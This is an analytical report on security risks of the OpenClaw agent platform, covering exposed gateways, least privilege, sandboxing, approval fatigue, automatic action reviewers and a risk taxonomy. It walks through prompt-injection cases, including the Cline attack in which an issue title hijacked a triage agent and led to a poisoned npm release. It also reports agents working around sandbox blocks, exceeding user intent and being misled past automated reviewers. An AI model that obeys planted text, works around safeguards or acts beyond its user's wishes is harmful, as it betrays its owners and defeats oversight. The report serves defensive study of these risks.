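The standard rules mostly target conventional websites. They cover risky database queries, but not the risk of an agent putting a folder name into its prompt. Semgrep's standard rules missed all 15 flaws that involved symbolic links (pointers from one file or folder to another), and the new rules found 13.

These rates are generous, though, because a scanner got credit for finding a flaw if it raised any alarm in a file that the later fix changed, even if the alarm concerned something else. The test also contained no sound code, so it didn't penalise rules that raise alarms everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues ran the expanded scanners on all of OpenClaw's code as it stood in June, each raised more than 3,400 alarms. One reviewer checked 25 alarms from each scanner and judged three of each 25 correct, a precision of 12%.

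With a combined sample of 50, the true precision could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%. An alarm also counted as correct if the code matched the risky pattern, whether or not an attacker could use it. The rules may be useful to an auditor with plenty of time, but a developer who received all these alarms would probably start ignoring them.

Some flaws leave nothing in the code for a scanner to detect. If a program's list of forbidden addresses omits one, the code looks like a correct program with a shorter list. Even with the new rules, the scanners found at most half of these incomplete lists. Authorization flaws are similarly hard to detect, because a scanner can detect whether a function performs a check but not whether it is the check the designer intended.

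Human reviewers are better able to ask about intentions. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (September 2026) summarises an audit in which experts from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the findings of AI-assisted research. They confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high in severity and none critical. Several involved permissions that changed or were lost during a task. For example, an agent might continue a long job with access that its owner had already withdrawn. OpenClaw has fixed the actionable flaws in its stable releases.

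### How many gateways strangers can reach

Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the public internet range from about a thousand to nearly half a million. Much of this range is due to growth in installations, but the counting methods also differ.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the agent's web page on one day. Cruz's company, Bitsight, scanned OpenClaw's default port every day for almost two weeks and counted every distinct installation. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports a count by another security company, SecurityScorecard. Claw Times repeats a VentureBeat interview from the RSAC security conference in March, in which a Cato Networks executive ran a live search on Censys. AI Insight Log, in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, describes a public "watchboard" that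 lists exposed agents.

| Reported by | Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | 1 to 27 January | All seen in general internet scans | Almost 1,000 |
| Censys | 31 January | Matching page titles on one day | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | All seen in daily scans of the default port | Over 30,000 |
| Constantinescu | 12 February | SecurityScorecard's count | Over 135,000 |
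| Claw Times | March | Live Censys search | Almost 500,000 |
| AI Insight Log | Not given | Entries on the watchboard | 250,586 |

The Censys figure for January is probably too low, because its search covered only the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", and Cruz had seen the first installations under the name OpenClaw the day before. Bitsight's total includes installations that were online for only one day but leaves out any that used a different port. SecurityScorecard's count rose sharply within a day of publication, which suggests that the scan was still finding existing installations.

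The March figure needs more caution because it is double the 230,000 that the same executive had found a week earlier. The increase may reflect a change in how the search engine recognised OpenClaw rather than new installations. The figure also predates version 2.0, which made installation easier, so it is a poor estimate for the end of the year.

None of these numbers counts the agents that a stranger could take over. A gateway is *reachable* if a stranger can connect to it, *misconfigured* if its settings are weaker than they should be, and *exploitable* if an attacker can make it do something. Censys found that most of the installations it saw required a token. If the token is long and random and the software is up to date, an attacker who reaches such a gateway would still need a stolen token or a new flaw to get in.

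A gateway can also be exploitable without being reachable from the internet. One that was kept on loopback but still ran the software from mid-January would not have appeared in any of these counts, yet its owner could have given an attacker control of it by clicking a malicious link.

Estimates of how many gateways are exploitable are rougher. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's warning that tens of thousands were open to takeover. Outside researchers usually have to infer this from signs such as the version number, since proving it would mean breaking in. The evidence is firmer for a smaller group. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites the journalist Brian Krebs's report that hundreds of exposed management pages were leaking complete configuration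 files, including API keys and other credentials.

### Agents in the cloud and the identities they inherit

Many of the exposed gateways run on rented servers. Cruz thinks this is the most common arrangement, partly because online influencers recommend it. Using a rented server keeps the agent away from the files on the owner's computer. But a cloud server may come with its own identity, which programs running on it can use without logging in.

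A company might put its cloud storage password in a server's environment variables, which are settings that every program on the server can read. If an agent on that server runs a command suggested by a stranger's document, the command can read the password too. It can do so without exploiting a software flaw, because the server is working as designed. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this kind of access "ambient authority".

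A shared company agent can also give people access they don't have themselves. If it logs in to the code repository under the company's identity, an employee with no access to a project can ask the agent to fetch its code. An attacker who steals that employee's account can do the same. It is safer to have the agent use a token that carries only the permissions of the person making the request, though this takes more work to manage.

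Automated build systems can extend an agent's reach further. An agent in a tight sandbox may still be able to start a build, which may run outside the sandbox with the passwords for the live product. The build logs may also contain secrets that the agent can read. A company that reviews only the agent's own permissions would miss both routes.

Goel tested four such risks on a small agent built with GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times. The agent exposed secrets from its environment in all ten runs of one scenario, and a build script leaked them in all ten runs of another. In a third, the agent followed planted instructions in nine runs. In the mildest scenario, it used the command line in four runs when a simpler file tool would have done, which the test counted as unsafe. Simple measures, such as removing the secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. The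 results show that an agent will readily use a password it can reach, but Goel chose the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the rates don't predict how often real cloud agents leak secrets.

Hosting companies also write their own installation instructions, which can override the maker's defaults. In August 2026, E2B's *Quick start* for running OpenClaw in its cloud told users to turn on insecure access to the web page, disable device checks and accept connections from other machines. It required a token, but if the user hadn't set one, the sample code used a fixed token that anyone could read in the guide.

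### What the maker fixes and what the owner chooses

Only OpenClaw's developers could fix the page that accepted an address from a link without checking it, although owners then had to install the fix. Owners choose the network address, the token's length, the sandbox and the agent's access to the customer file. But the developers influence those choices through the defaults they set and the error messages they write, including one that showed frustrated users which check to turn off.

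OpenClaw has tightened several of its defaults since January.

| Setting | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network exposure with no login | Possible before the OpenClaw name | Gateway refuses to start |
| Very weak tokens | One letter accepted | Blank and sample tokens refused; audit warns below 24 characters |
| Requests through an unregistered proxy | Could pass as local | Gateway refuses them |
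| Switch that disables device checks | Worked | Has no effect |

On 10 March, the day of CNCERT/CC's alert, a developer changed the gateway so that it "fails closed", according to the history of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026). This means that when the gateway can't find the password it should check, it now refuses access instead of letting people in. The shared date doesn't show that the alert prompted the change.

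Some gaps remain. According to OpenClaw's description, the gateway would still start with a one-letter token, because only the separate audit flags short tokens. Containers still listen on every network by default, though they now start that way only if a login is set up. Nearly all the changes make it harder for a stranger to get in but do little to limit the damage if one does.

The owner's settings also depend on the maker's code to enforce them. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.20 that let a model influenced by injected text change protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's login. If the agent had access to the tool for managing the gateway, a single email could have changed these settings even when the owner had configured them correctly.

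OpenClaw has no central way to update every installation, Claw Times points out, so fixes and better defaults reach only the owners who install them. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations keep rising after the project became OpenClaw, even though the old version could still run without a login.

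## Which controls limit which class of risk

Some controls, such as a gateway password, apply to only one class of risk, while least privilege, isolation, human approval and logging each apply to several.

Li and colleagues match engineering principles to the four classes of risk. They propose least privilege mainly against prompt injection and misoperation. They propose isolation against deployment vulnerabilities and expect it to help against prompt injection and hostile extensions too. Extension governance, which means checking who made an extension and limiting what it may do, addresses supply-chain compromise. Logging supports all of these controls, mostly after something has gone wrong. Human approval appears in their research agenda rather than among the principles, and they ask there how a system could stop risky actions without overwhelming the people who approve them. They derived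 the mapping from how the controls work and did not test it.

The original diagram uses the same kind of arrow for controls that make an attack harder and controls that reduce the damage. An agent's owner needs to tell these apart, because restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage but doesn't make the agent harder to fool. The table below separates the two effects and adds approval. Like the original mapping, it is based on reasoning about mechanisms.

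| Control | Prompt injection | Misoperation | Extension supply-chain risk | Deployment vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits damage: a fooled agent has less to leak or delete | Limits damage: a wrong guess can't touch files the agent can't open | Limits damage: a script gets only the agent's access, if it runs under the agent's account | Limits damage: an intruder who commands the agent gets only its access |
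| Isolation | Limits damage: data has fewer ways out | Limits damage: a mistake stays inside the sandbox | Limits damage: it confines code on the owner's machine, but not on a publisher's server | Prevents some attacks: strangers can't connect to a gateway on a private network |
| Human approval | Prevents, if the person notices that the action is odd | Prevents, if the person compares the action with what they meant | Little effect: a script can act without any request from the agent | Little effect: an intruder with the owner's authority can approve the action |
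| Logging | Helps detection: it shows what the agent read before it acted | Helps detection: it shows what the agent changed | Helps detection: it shows which extension ran, but perhaps not what its script did | Helps detection: it shows unfamiliar connections, unless the intruder erases them |
| Extension governance | Little effect: the hostile text arrives in ordinary mail | Little effect: an agent can misread a request without any extensions | Prevents, if the check catches the extension before it runs | Little effect: the flaw is in the agent's own software or settings |

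### Narrowing the invoice agent's permissions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The operating system or an outside service enforces the limit, so it holds even when the model attempts an action it shouldn't.

At the start, the invoice firm's agent can do anything the owner's login allows. She could narrow this in five steps.

1. **Give the agent its own account on the computer.** The account can open the invoice folders and the payments spreadsheet, but not the customer file. A stranger could then no longer get that file by any of the four routes, as long as the PDF skill and the gateway also run under the new account.
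2. **Let it add invoices but not delete or overwrite them.** If it misunderstands "clear out the old invoices", it gets an error. In return, the owner has to move misfiled invoices herself.
3. **Restrict its email to one fixed reply.** The agent can confirm receipt to the sender, with no attachments and no free text, so a planted instruction can't get data out in the reply.
4. **Remove general commands and web access.** The agent keeps the few tools it needs and connects only to the mail service and the model provider. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could upload files without using email.
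5. **Limit the hours.** Its email key works only during the morning run. An intruder who takes over the gateway at night can't use it to open the mailbox.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete.

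None of these steps stops the agent from copying a criminal's account number from a forged invoice into the payments spreadsheet, because the agent needs write access to that spreadsheet to do its job.

The owner also loses some convenience, because she can't use her phone to ask the agent to look up a customer or send records to the accountant. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a more flexible approach that grants permissions for one task and revokes them afterwards. It notes that this fits poorly with recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, which is one of the main reasons people want agents.

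Narrow permissions also help when someone with little authority can instruct an agent that has a lot of it. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent installs updates, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write anywhere on the system, so it does both and destroys the evidence. If it only had permission to install updates, the second task would fail.

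Few studies have tested how much protection least privilege gives, and the results are mixed. Removing secrets from the agent's environment helped in Goel's small cloud tests. Progent's policy blocked some injection attacks but left agents failing most of their ordinary tasks.

### What isolation costs

Isolation restricts the agent and every program it starts, including a script in a hostile skill. A sandbox can make folders read-only, limit network connections to approved sites and withhold administrator rights.

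In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a boundary reduces an agent's usefulness. They ran 12 models, each in a coding agent, on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task. In the open setting, agents had administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable disk. The strictest setting removed administrator rights, made most of the disk read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of about 205 domains. The operating system enforced these limits, and agents learned of them only when an action failed.

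Every agent succeeded less often and cost more to run in the strictest setting, but the trade-off varied between agents. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, while its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in costs, 16%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Part of this loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the strict setting forbids. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Withholding administrator rights alone caused 5.6 points of that 7.4-point drop.

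Most of the drop came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50 tasks, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. Isolation therefore seems to reduce success very little when it still allows an agent's usual way of working. It would probably have little effect on the invoice agent, although the tasks tested were all technical and none resembled office work.

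Agents rarely gave up when the system blocked them. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building blocked software from its source code. Inside a tight boundary, this persistence mostly wastes money. It is more dangerous when the agent can reach a powerful credential, as in the PocketOS deletion.

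The study measured the drawbacks of these restrictions, not whether they stop attacks. Even the strictest setting left files readable, so it could have protected the firm's old invoices from deletion but wouldn't have hidden the customer file. A list of permitted sites also has to exclude sites where an agent could post data. OpenAI (2026) runs its own coding agents with a network policy that allows expected sites, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

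*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites an evaluation with 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences worked only 17% of the time on average. Sandbox escapes were among the hardest attacks to stop, so an owner shouldn't treat a sandbox as a guarantee.

### Why people approve almost everything

An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows a person what it is about to do. This can stop an injected or mistaken action before it does harm, but only if the person reads and understands the prompt.

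Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

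Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits habituation, in which people stop reading requests after approving dozens of harmless ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the invoice firm's owner would. That could partly explain the low overall rate, but not why the rate fell as sessions went on.

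Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual actions. Many of the plan rejections probably come from users who want a different design and haven't spotted a danger. Still, the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to a stream of small ones.

Many users also bypass permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run commands without approval. Nearly all of them had allowed either every command or a whole programming language, such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so allowing Python permits almost as much as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

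Some of OpenAI's staff do the same thing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only the illusion of oversight. Approval prompts may even be worse than none if an owner grants wider permissions because she believes she is checking every step.

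### Automatic checks in place of prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March. In August the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in October it said most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April.

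According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit the current project without a check. A model checks riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, so text planted in them can't influence it directly. The agent's explanations are also withheld, so the agent can't use them to persuade the model to approve an action.

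The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower review reconsiders only the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The full process also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Misoperation is therefore hard to check automatically, because the answer often depends on what the user meant.

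When dangerous actions are rare, even an accurate check produces many false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a check with the early rates would stop about eight of the ten dangerous actions in 10,000 and block about 40 harmless ones. For this reason, when Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer route, rather than asking the user every time. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

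In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so adding human review of this kind would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 commands (89.6%).

The comparison is probably biased towards the automatic check, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the hardest real cases depend on whether the user consented. Anthropic also ran the study to support its own product. Its data from real use also favours the automatic check, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

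OpenAI combines its reviewer with a sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, the sandbox prevented far more interruptions than the reviewer did. Of those actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

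In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached and 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. But human and automated testers also found ways to mislead it into approving actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer only evaluates requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files inside the sandbox.

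Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. The invoice firm's owner could get an approval prompt only when a supplier's account number has changed, and the agent would file everything else without asking. The program should trigger that prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

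### What a log can and cannot do

A log can help someone prevent further harmful actions only after the first one has happened. If the invoice agent sends a customer file to a stranger on Monday and the owner reads the log that evening, she can shut the agent down before it handles Tuesday's mail.

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed. OpenAI also records the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and any approval decisions. When a security product reports something odd, another AI agent compares the alert with these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The records help the team tell an attack from a harmless mistake or normal work, though OpenAI gives no figures for how often this works.

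A log is also less useful when an attacker acts through a trusted agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. Every log entry looks legitimate, which delays discovery.

The problem is worse because agents produce long, repetitive records and a small firm has nobody to read them. The owner would do better with a short daily list of unusual events, such as a reply with an attachment, a deleted file or a new login.

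The agent shouldn't be able to alter its own log. The Directorate's guidance recommends separating agents from their logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person approves it. The invoice firm could send its log to an outside service, using a key that can add entries but not remove them.

### What OpenClaw users advise each other

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what OpenClaw users recommend. The researchers found 162 posts that described a concrete security concern among more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. They extracted 543 suggestions from the comments on those 162 posts and sorted them into seven groups.

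| Advice | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% |
| Isolation | 17% |
| Monitoring and auditing | 14% |
| Checking skills and plugins | 12% |
| Managing passwords and keys | 10% |
| Human oversight | 10% |
| Network restrictions | 10% |

The shares measure how often people gave each kind of advice, not how well it works, since nobody tested whether those who followed it had fewer incidents. They also depend on what the original posts were about. Weak access control was the most common problem in the reports that Akhond and colleagues collected, so it isn't surprising that advice about access came up most often.

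Some of the advice is easy to apply. One commenter suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes to a project. Another described asking the agent for confirmation before it makes any changes, but this isn't a reliable barrier if it is only an instruction in the conversation.

### Who can apply which control

The invoice firm's owner can't apply all of these controls herself. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among several parties, which in her case are roughly the following.

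| Party | In the invoice firm's case | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Train the model to resist injection and respect limits |
| Harness provider | OpenClaw's developers | Set safe defaults and build the sandbox, prompts and logs |
| Tool provider | The PDF skill's publisher | Ask for few permissions and disclose what the skill does |
| Third party | The email service | Offer keys that allow only certain actions |
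| Deployer | The owner, when she installs the agent | Create the separate account, restrict the network and store the logs elsewhere |
| User | The owner, when she sends requests | Choose suitable tasks, answer prompts and withdraw permissions |

The Australian Signals Directorate addresses most of its design advice to developers, and its advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. The later stages depend on the earlier ones, because an operator can't use a key with limited permissions if the email service doesn't offer one, or check a log if the developer didn't build one.

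In a large company, administrators can also stop employees from changing the controls that restrict them. OpenAI, for example, requires its staff's coding agents to run in a sandbox, through settings that employees can't override. The invoice firm's owner is both administrator and user, so nothing stops her from loosening a rule when she's busy.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes three obstacles these users face: they don't recognise the risk, can't find clear instructions, and lack the skills to follow them. It proposes a skill called Aegis4All, which audits an OpenClaw installation and guides the user through repairs. The skill could help with unsafe settings, but it is another extension that the user has to trust.

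For now, the Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Filing invoices might qualify once the agent no longer has access to the customer file. Recording suppliers' bank details probably doesn't, because one wrong account number could send a payment to a criminal.

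## How well the four classes sort real incidents

An owner who puts an incident in the wrong class may choose the wrong control, such as adding a mail filter when the fault was an exposed password. Nobody seems to have tested whether different people would sort the same incidents into the four classes in the same way. The closest data come from reports that researchers sorted for another purpose.

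### Regrouping 521 reported weaknesses

Akhond and colleagues also classified the problems behind the security advice they collected from OpenClaw users. They combined their 162 Reddit posts with 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where people report faults to the developers. Annotators matched each report to one or more entries in the CWE list, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. This produced 521 labels of 59 types, which the team grouped under eight headings.

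The study doesn't use the four classes, so the last column of this table is only an approximation.

| Heading | Typical problem | Labels | Share | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An exposed gateway or very broad permissions | 184 | 35.3% | Deployment vulnerability |
| Exposure | Keys or chats visible to the wrong people | 96 | 18.4% | Deployment vulnerability |
| Injection | Outside text that steers the agent or the program | 87 | 16.7% | Prompt injection |
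| Execution | An untrusted skill or dependency that runs code | 61 | 11.7% | Extension supply-chain risk |
| Secrets | Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% | Deployment vulnerability |
| Network | Unsafe network settings | 22 | 4.2% | Deployment vulnerability |
| Resources | Runaway loops and costs | 18 | 3.5% | Misoperation |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% | Deployment vulnerability |

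Deployment vulnerabilities then account for 355 labels (68.1%), prompt injection for 87 (16.7%), extensions for 61 (11.7%) and misoperation for 18 (3.5%). Deployment's large share fits the audit of OpenClaw's advisories, in which authorization bypass was the most common flaw.

These are shares of reported concerns, not of incidents. A label means a report contains evidence of a weakness. The researchers didn't check whether anyone could exploit it. For example, one post labelled as prompt injection warns only that a malicious email "could" steal data.

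Reports that list many worries also count for more, because they receive more labels. The Reddit posts received about two labels each, and the GitHub issues barely more than one. One post about exposed gateways received five, including leaked information, weak access control and badly protected credentials, though an owner would probably describe most of that as one badly configured installation.

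The injection heading also covers more than prompt injection. Its most common entry is "improper input validation", an ordinary programming error, and most GitHub issues in this group are of that kind. Some of the 87 labels therefore belong under deployment.

### Why software codes hide misoperation

The 3.5% figure for misoperation is almost certainly too low. The CWE list describes flaws in software, but an agent can delete the wrong folder while every program involved works as intended. An annotator then has to pick the nearest flaw, such as a missing permission check.

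One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Akhond and colleagues give this as an example of an access problem, but the agent could equally have gone further than its user wanted. The complaint alone isn't enough to tell which.

The Resources heading contains a clear case of misoperation, in which an agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. But an attacker can also exhaust a system's resources, so some of the 18 labels may belong in other classes.

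The researchers' search method adds to the undercount of misoperation. They based their search prompt on example posts about problems such as data leaks and unauthorised access, and they took only GitHub issues that already had a security tag. Someone whose agent had misfiled an invoice would probably report it as an ordinary bug, without that tag. Al Hasan and Biswas instead collected 547 failures of coding agents during ordinary work, nearly all of which would count as misoperation. Misoperation therefore makes up 3.5% of the first collection and almost all of the second, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of how common it is.

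Deployment problems seem to dominate what OpenClaw users report as security concerns despite this uncertainty, but the order of the other three classes means little. Reclassifying 44 of the 184 access labels as misoperation would put that class ahead of extensions, and reclassifying 70 would put it ahead of prompt injection. Deployment would lose first place only if at least 169 were reclassified.

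Two annotators agreed exactly on 95% of the posts and 97% of the issues, so careless labelling isn't the explanation. The catalogue they used has no entry for a misunderstood request. The researchers evidently noticed this gap, because they added six "agent-specific" mechanisms to explain what the software codes miss. One is that an agent running unattended can repeat a costly action many times before its owner notices.

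### One attack in three classes

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw without asking for it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's account. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the underlying flaw, gives another in *Clinejection* (2026). In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury reconstructs the attack from archived GitHub records.

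1. **A helpful agent.** In December 2025, Cline set up an agent based on Claude to read and answer new issues on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands.
2. **An unsafe input.** The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt. Khan found that a title containing instructions could make the agent run a stranger's code. Khan reported this on 1 January, sent several reminders and got no useful reply.
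3. **A shared store.** The agent had few permissions of its own. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there for the release job to run, and that job had the publishing credentials.
4. **The injection.** On 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue with such a title and closed it within minutes. Bargury concludes that its owner had copied the method from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time.
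5. **A failed repair.** Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. A day later, Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked. Cline answered that it had revoked them all.
6. **The release.** Eight days after the attempted repair, someone used the surviving token to publish the altered version.

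The link between the fourth and sixth steps is likely but unproven. Bargury is highly confident that the same person was behind both, while Khan writes only that it was "presumably" the same person. Someone has deleted the account and the code it used, and Cline doesn't identify the intruder.

The case belongs in a different class depending on what one asks about it.

| Question | Answer | Class |
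|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | An agent followed instructions in an issue title | Prompt injection |
| Why could the attacker reach the releases? | The agent could run commands for strangers and shared a cache with the release job, and a stolen token stayed active | Deployment vulnerability |
| How did it affect users? | An update installed software they hadn't chosen | Extension supply-chain risk |

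The attack on Cline began with a prompt injection, but Cline responded by repairing its deployment. It removed the agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. It also now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working. None of these changes would make a model better at resisting injections. That was sensible, because a more resistant model would still have been able to run commands while taking requests from strangers. Failures are usually sorted by how they began because that determines the repair, but in this case it mostly didn't.

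The developers who installed the altered version faced only a supply-chain attack, not a prompt injection, because their own agents read no hostile text. The supply-chain label fits loosely, since Cline's program is an agent and not an extension to one. It applies only because Li and colleagues, who proposed the four classes, count a compromised "update channel" as part of extension risk.

Deleting the wrong token was a mistake about the state of a system, much like the ones agents make. Cline's staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The four classes don't cover this error because a person made it.

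People also disagree about how serious the incident was. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its gateway. Cline agreed. Bargury objects that a stranger had become able to publish Cline's software, which is about as bad as such a breach can get. The researcher and Cline were judging the damage done, while Bargury was judging the damage that was possible, so a record of the incident should probably include both.

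Attacks that cross classes are easy to construct from known flaws. *ASTELD* describes four such chains for OpenClaw. In one, a malicious skill rewrites the agent's memory files, and the agent follows the planted text in a later session. The attack starts in the supply chain and continues as prompt injection. These chains are possible attacks rather than recorded incidents, but they make it doubtful that Cline was a rare exception. An incident count therefore needs either to allow several labels per incident or to set a rule beforehand for which of the three questions determines the label.

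### Disputed boundaries

Li and colleagues accept that an incident can belong to more than one class. They divide an agent's work into eight stages and name only the dominant class for each. Most of their choices are reasonable, but some conflict with their definitions.

The taxonomy lists "unsafe command construction" under misoperation, which it defines as requiring no attacker and starting with a misunderstood goal. Suppose a supplier gives an attachment a name that contains a hidden command. The invoice firm's agent correctly asks to save the file. The program around the model then builds a command from the name without cleaning it, and the computer runs the hidden part. This example has an attacker, and the model understood its goal. The fault is an ordinary coding error, so it belongs under deployment vulnerabilities.

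Over-privileged tools are in the same row of their table, but excess privilege doesn't belong to any single class because it makes every kind of failure more damaging.

Li and colleagues also list dependencies twice, as "dependency flaws" under deployment and as unverified dependencies under extension risk. Both placements can be right if intent is the dividing line. An accidental bug in a library is then a deployment vulnerability, while a trojan planted there, as in the Axios attack, is a supply-chain compromise. The distinction affects the response, because an update is often enough for a bug, but the owner has to assume that a trojan has already stolen her passwords.

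Another hard case involves no attacker. When a long session fills the model's context, the surrounding program may replace the older text with a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, warn that the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions. The model no longer had the instruction when it made its decision, but to the owner it looks as if the agent misunderstood or ignored a clear order.

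Li, Fung and colleagues classify harmful uses of tools by root cause instead of surface behaviour. By that rule, the lost instruction is a deployment vulnerability because the fault is in the program that wrote the summary. Training the model to follow instructions more carefully would not help. The program should store such instructions separately and add them back after every summary.

The table puts its final two stages, replies and logs, under deployment. But an agent can reveal a password in a reply because a web page contained instructions to do so, because the agent misjudged what the user needed, or because a faulty program put the password in an error message. Since the table allows only one class for each stage, it can show where the harm appeared but not why, which is what a class should describe.

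### Harm that fits none of the classes

Suppose the invoice firm's owner tells her agent to send forged payment demands to her customers. The agent understands her correctly, its skills are not malicious, its gateway is secure and no outsider has influenced it. None of the four classes applies, because they mostly describe harm to the people who run an agent, and here the owner is using hers to harm her customers.

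Li, Fung and colleagues put this kind of direct misuse first among ten categories of risk, which they use to compare 40 safety benchmarks. They cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed roughly half of a set of harmful tasks without any jailbreak. That figure is a poor guide to current models, but direct misuse needs different safeguards from those discussed so far, because narrow permissions chosen by the owner do little to stop the owner from misusing the agent.

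They also ran 12 models on four benchmarks that cover misuse, indirect prompt injection, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. The models ranked very differently across the benchmarks, with a Kendall's *W* of only 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (full agreement). Four benchmarks are too few for a firm conclusion, but doing well on one of these risks seems to predict little about how a model will do on the others. That is a reason to test for each risk separately, and to include misuse.

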